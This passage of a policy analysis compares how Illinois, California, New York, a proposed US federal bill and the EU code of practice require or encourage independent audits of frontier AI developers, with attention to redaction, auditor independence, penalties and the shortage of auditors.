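The state may see only the redacted audit report that the public sees. Cooley, a law firm, says developers have to give the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but the engrossed text specifies a redacted copy. Officials who ask for access to the report also get it "with redactions." The drafters may have intended something else, because another clause keeps unredacted audit reports held by the officials out of public records, which would be pointless if they never held any. The attorney general could probably obtain the full text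 during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which might be in the text the company removed.

A company violates the act simply by breaking its own framework, so an honest audit report could give the attorney general a case. This is the closest the act comes to making companies fix what an audit finds. But the fictional company would pay at most $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and paying the fine wouldn't oblige the fictional company to connect its coding tool to the monitoring system.

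The first reports may also cover little or arrive late. The duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 will have no earlier year of compliance with the Illinois act to examine. The company must "retain" an auditor every year, but the act doesn't say when the auditor has to finish, and the 30 days for publication begin only when the company receives the report. An audit of a full year will probably not appear before 2029.

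Most of these gaps would need only a few extra sentences in the act, for example:

"The Agency shall select the auditor from qualified applicants. By 31 March each year, the auditor shall send the developer and the Agency, on the same day, its full report on the previous calendar year and a list of every request the developer refused. Within 30 days, the developer shall file a dated repair plan for each material deviation. The auditor shall test each repair, and the Agency may suspend the affected tool or model if a repair is late."

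Companies would object most to the first and last of these sentences. The other two would place little burden on them and, even on their own, would make the audit much harder to ignore.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require most of the same documents from companies as Illinois's law, but they don't require anyone to check them. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws.

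Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new model, report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A company that used none can comply by saying so, though it may find that embarrassing if its rivals used several.

These laws still help auditors. They make companies turn private intentions into published promises, which gives auditors something to check. They also make it risky to publish a false promise. In California, a company that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

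The three laws are so similar that a company will probably write one framework for all of them, so an Illinois audit could also help California and New York. If the auditor reports that the company failed to follow that framework, officials in those states can read the report on the company's website and ask whether the company broke their laws too.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. State Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial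 Intelligence Safety Risks*.

#### The register

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed SB 53 would count, but a study like METR's of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research probably wouldn't.

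The conflict rules are better than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't review its own work. It also can't assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access and suggest ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate.

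Lawmakers weakened one of the bill's independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the work ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the new ones, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

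The bigger problem is that the report goes only to the company. The state can investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, but outsiders can't easily complain about a report they have never seen. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditors' employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

Registration may also mislead customers. Auditors must give the state their standard procedures and a description of their services, but the law doesn't require the state to test their skill before registering them. Auditors must also display their registration number in all their advertising, where it will look like an endorsement, even though the state's website must say that registration is not one.

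#### State-recognised verifiers

SB 813 addresses skill more directly. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency has to publish criteria for recognising verifiers that take into account their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It also has to develop procedures for suspending or removing them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a company pay its verifier market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier has to report to the legislature every year on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

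The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a state commission to write two audit standards, a minimum one for legal compliance and an advanced one for companies that went well beyond what the law required. The final law drops the commission and mostly concerns who may be a verifier. California could therefore end up with well-qualified verifiers who apply very different tests.

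The bill's effect on lawsuits also changed greatly as it moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the earlier versions. The first would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or damage. The next would have had courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final version, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm.

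The final version is much safer for victims because it lets a judge decide how much weight an audit deserves, as Connecticut's law on hiring software does. A company can use a careful audit in its defense, and a victim can use one that found a fault the company never fixed.

California may have been preparing for a later audit requirement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of the 2025 version, says the register would help identify reliable auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future". Creating the register before requiring audits is sensible, provided the requirement follows.

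### The FRONTIER Act bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill would impose two separate audit duties (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. The wording is almost the same as in Illinois, but it fixes some important weaknesses. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the company would have to send unredacted copies of anything it published with redactions to the federal regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any loss of control of a frontier model would be a reportable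 incident, even if no one was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would very probably qualify.

Each day of a violation would carry a separate fine of up to $1 million. If the fictional company's 11 weeks of incomplete monitoring violated its framework, it could owe $77 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

#### Licensed verifiers

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, including those for models that only its staff use, and would report at least every six months. If it found the monitoring gap, events would run as follows:

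1. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the company sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted report.
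5. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the repair.

None of the other laws sets out follow-up in this much detail. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could also challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary could read the full text in private before deciding whether the redaction was justified. Disputes over publication need a neutral referee, and this process comes close to providing one, although the referee would be a political appointee.

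The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when the company must take corrective action, but it doesn't directly require the company to make the recommended repairs. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A serious fault that was not an emergency might therefore go unrepaired until the Under Secretary's rules existed.

#### Whether verifiers would be honest

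The developer would still choose its verifier, but the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like the surprise re-checks in the Gujarat experiment. The bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so an official who is busy or friendly to the developer might order none.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate repair and been ignored. This would give it a reason to report faults plainly. However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and the victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would therefore have little to fear except losing its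 licence, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to take a licence away if only three or four organisations had one.

#### What the verifier would have to decide

Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brought $100 billion in benefits but had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation. But most people would not accept that chance of such a disaster, and the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited.

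A real verifier would have to guess both sides of this comparison, the value of new medicines and the chance of an event that has never happened, and a high guess for the medicines could justify almost any risk. This clause is the most likely to make the federal assessments symbolic. Congress or the Under Secretary could instead set the maximum acceptable chance of each kind of disaster and leave the verifier to judge whether the evidence shows that the company's risk is below each limit.

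#### The effect on state law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says this drew substantial criticism. Under the new bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The bill would override state law on at least one point, because its protection of verifiers from lawsuits also covers state claims.

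Illinois has already planned for a federal law. A developer could satisfy the Illinois act by complying with federal rules that the state had designated as equivalent, but only if those rules required independent audits at least as strict as those in the act. The White House accord couldn't qualify because it doesn't require anything.

Even if the federal bill became law on 1 January 2027, the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until mid-2028 at the earliest. The licensing rules would be due by the end of June 2027, and developers would have a year from the first licence to comply.

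### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company can show that it complies by signing and following a code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter calls for outside evaluators to test these models in addition to the company's own testing.

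A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives an excuse to a company whose terms are so poor that no good evaluator will accept them.

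The evaluators test the model, but the code doesn't require them to check whether the company followed its own framework. Their work is therefore closer to the evaluation stage of an audit than to a whole audit. The company reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. The EU requires less of the outside evaluator but gives the regulator much more power.

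### The laws side by side

The last row of the table names the provision most likely to make each arrangement symbolic.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act bill | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to be audited? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Yes, every year, and the largest also need a licensed verifier | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |
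| What are the criteria? | The act's rules and the company's framework | No audit criteria | Industry standards and the verifier's own methods | The company's framework; for the largest, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | The model's risks |
| Who selects and pays? | The company | No auditor | The company, if it hires one | The company, which must pick a licensed verifier for the second duty | The company |
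| What access? | Materials "reasonably necessary" | None | No right of access, but the report must state gaps | Materials, records, staff and systems | "Appropriate" access |
| What disclosure? | Redacted report within 30 days | Frameworks, and reports on new models | Audit report to the company only | Redacted report within 30 days, and the full text to the regulator | Report to the AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
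| What remedies? | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines for breaking published promises | Auditors can lose their registration or recognition | Fines of up to $1 million a day, repair plans and emergency suspension | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Who supervises the auditors? | Nobody | Nobody | A state agency | A federal regulator | Nobody, though the AI Office supervises companies |
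| What is most likely to make it symbolic? | The company can write and rewrite its own standard | A company can report that it used no outside evaluator | No developer has to hire an auditor | Uncertain benefits can excuse a large risk | A company can go without evaluators if it finds none |

In Illinois, the redaction rules are almost as serious a weakness as vague frameworks. A company can use the rules to hide a finding, but if its framework is vague enough, the auditor may have nothing to report.

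The laws would work better combined than any of them does alone. Illinois could require its auditors to meet California's conflict-of-interest rules and adopt the federal bill's terms on access and follow-up. No law in the table stops companies from choosing their own auditors, though that reform matters most for honest reporting.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. The federal bill has a lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, and a $600,000 audit could cost a company that had barely passed it about 3.6% of its annual revenue. But such a company would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add less than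 0.2% to that. Staff time and delayed launches could cost far more than the auditor's fee, but nobody has a good estimate of those costs.

The register also costs public money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. The final law lets the state recover its costs through auditors' fees. If 100 auditors split that amount equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford. The state could avoid this by basing fees on each auditor's income.

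The three frontier laws share a template, which weakens companies' further objection that state rules may conflict. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but two rules conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. An auditor who satisfies California's stricter conflict-of-interest rules would normally satisfy those of Illinois too. SB 813 also requires the state to let one audit meet several similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois has barred its cities from adding their own rules for frontier models. The objection would become much stronger if ten states each demanded a separate audit with different tests. States could prevent that with a clause accepting equivalent audits from other states. The equivalence clause in the Illinois act covers only federal rules.

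A third worry is that audits protect large companies from smaller rivals. The thresholds address most of this worry, since the companies that must pay for audits are the large ones. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. Start-ups could still face pressure to get audited if big customers came to expect an audit from every supplier. Large companies may also influence the rules. California's working groups on verifiers must include engineers from competing AI companies. The state may consult start-ups too, but they have fewer people to send to meetings. The thresholds could also exempt a dangerous model if a small company trained it. A better rule would also cover any company, whatever its revenue, whose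 model passed a set level of dangerous ability, and would provide public money to help pay for the audit.

The shortage of auditors is the most practical problem. According to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks, and warned that a register without them would create distrust. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison supports having AI audits one day, but AI auditors lack the agreed standards that financial auditors have.

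The laws deal with the shortage of auditors in different ways. Illinois gives companies about 18 months between signature and the first audits, but makes no exception if they can't find a competent auditor. California's criteria for verifiers are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register may not open until a year later, so some of the first Illinois auditors may start work before any state has checked their skills. The federal bill lets verifiers subcontract specialist work but holds them responsible for the result, and it requires a yearly report on whether there are enough verifiers. But its deadline for all the largest developers runs from the day the first verifier with room for a client gets a licence. If that verifier could take only one client, the other companies would have a year to find verifiers that might not exist. The deadline for each company should run only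 from the day a licensed verifier is free to take it on. Until then, the regulator could require a smaller audit of whether the company kept its published promises.
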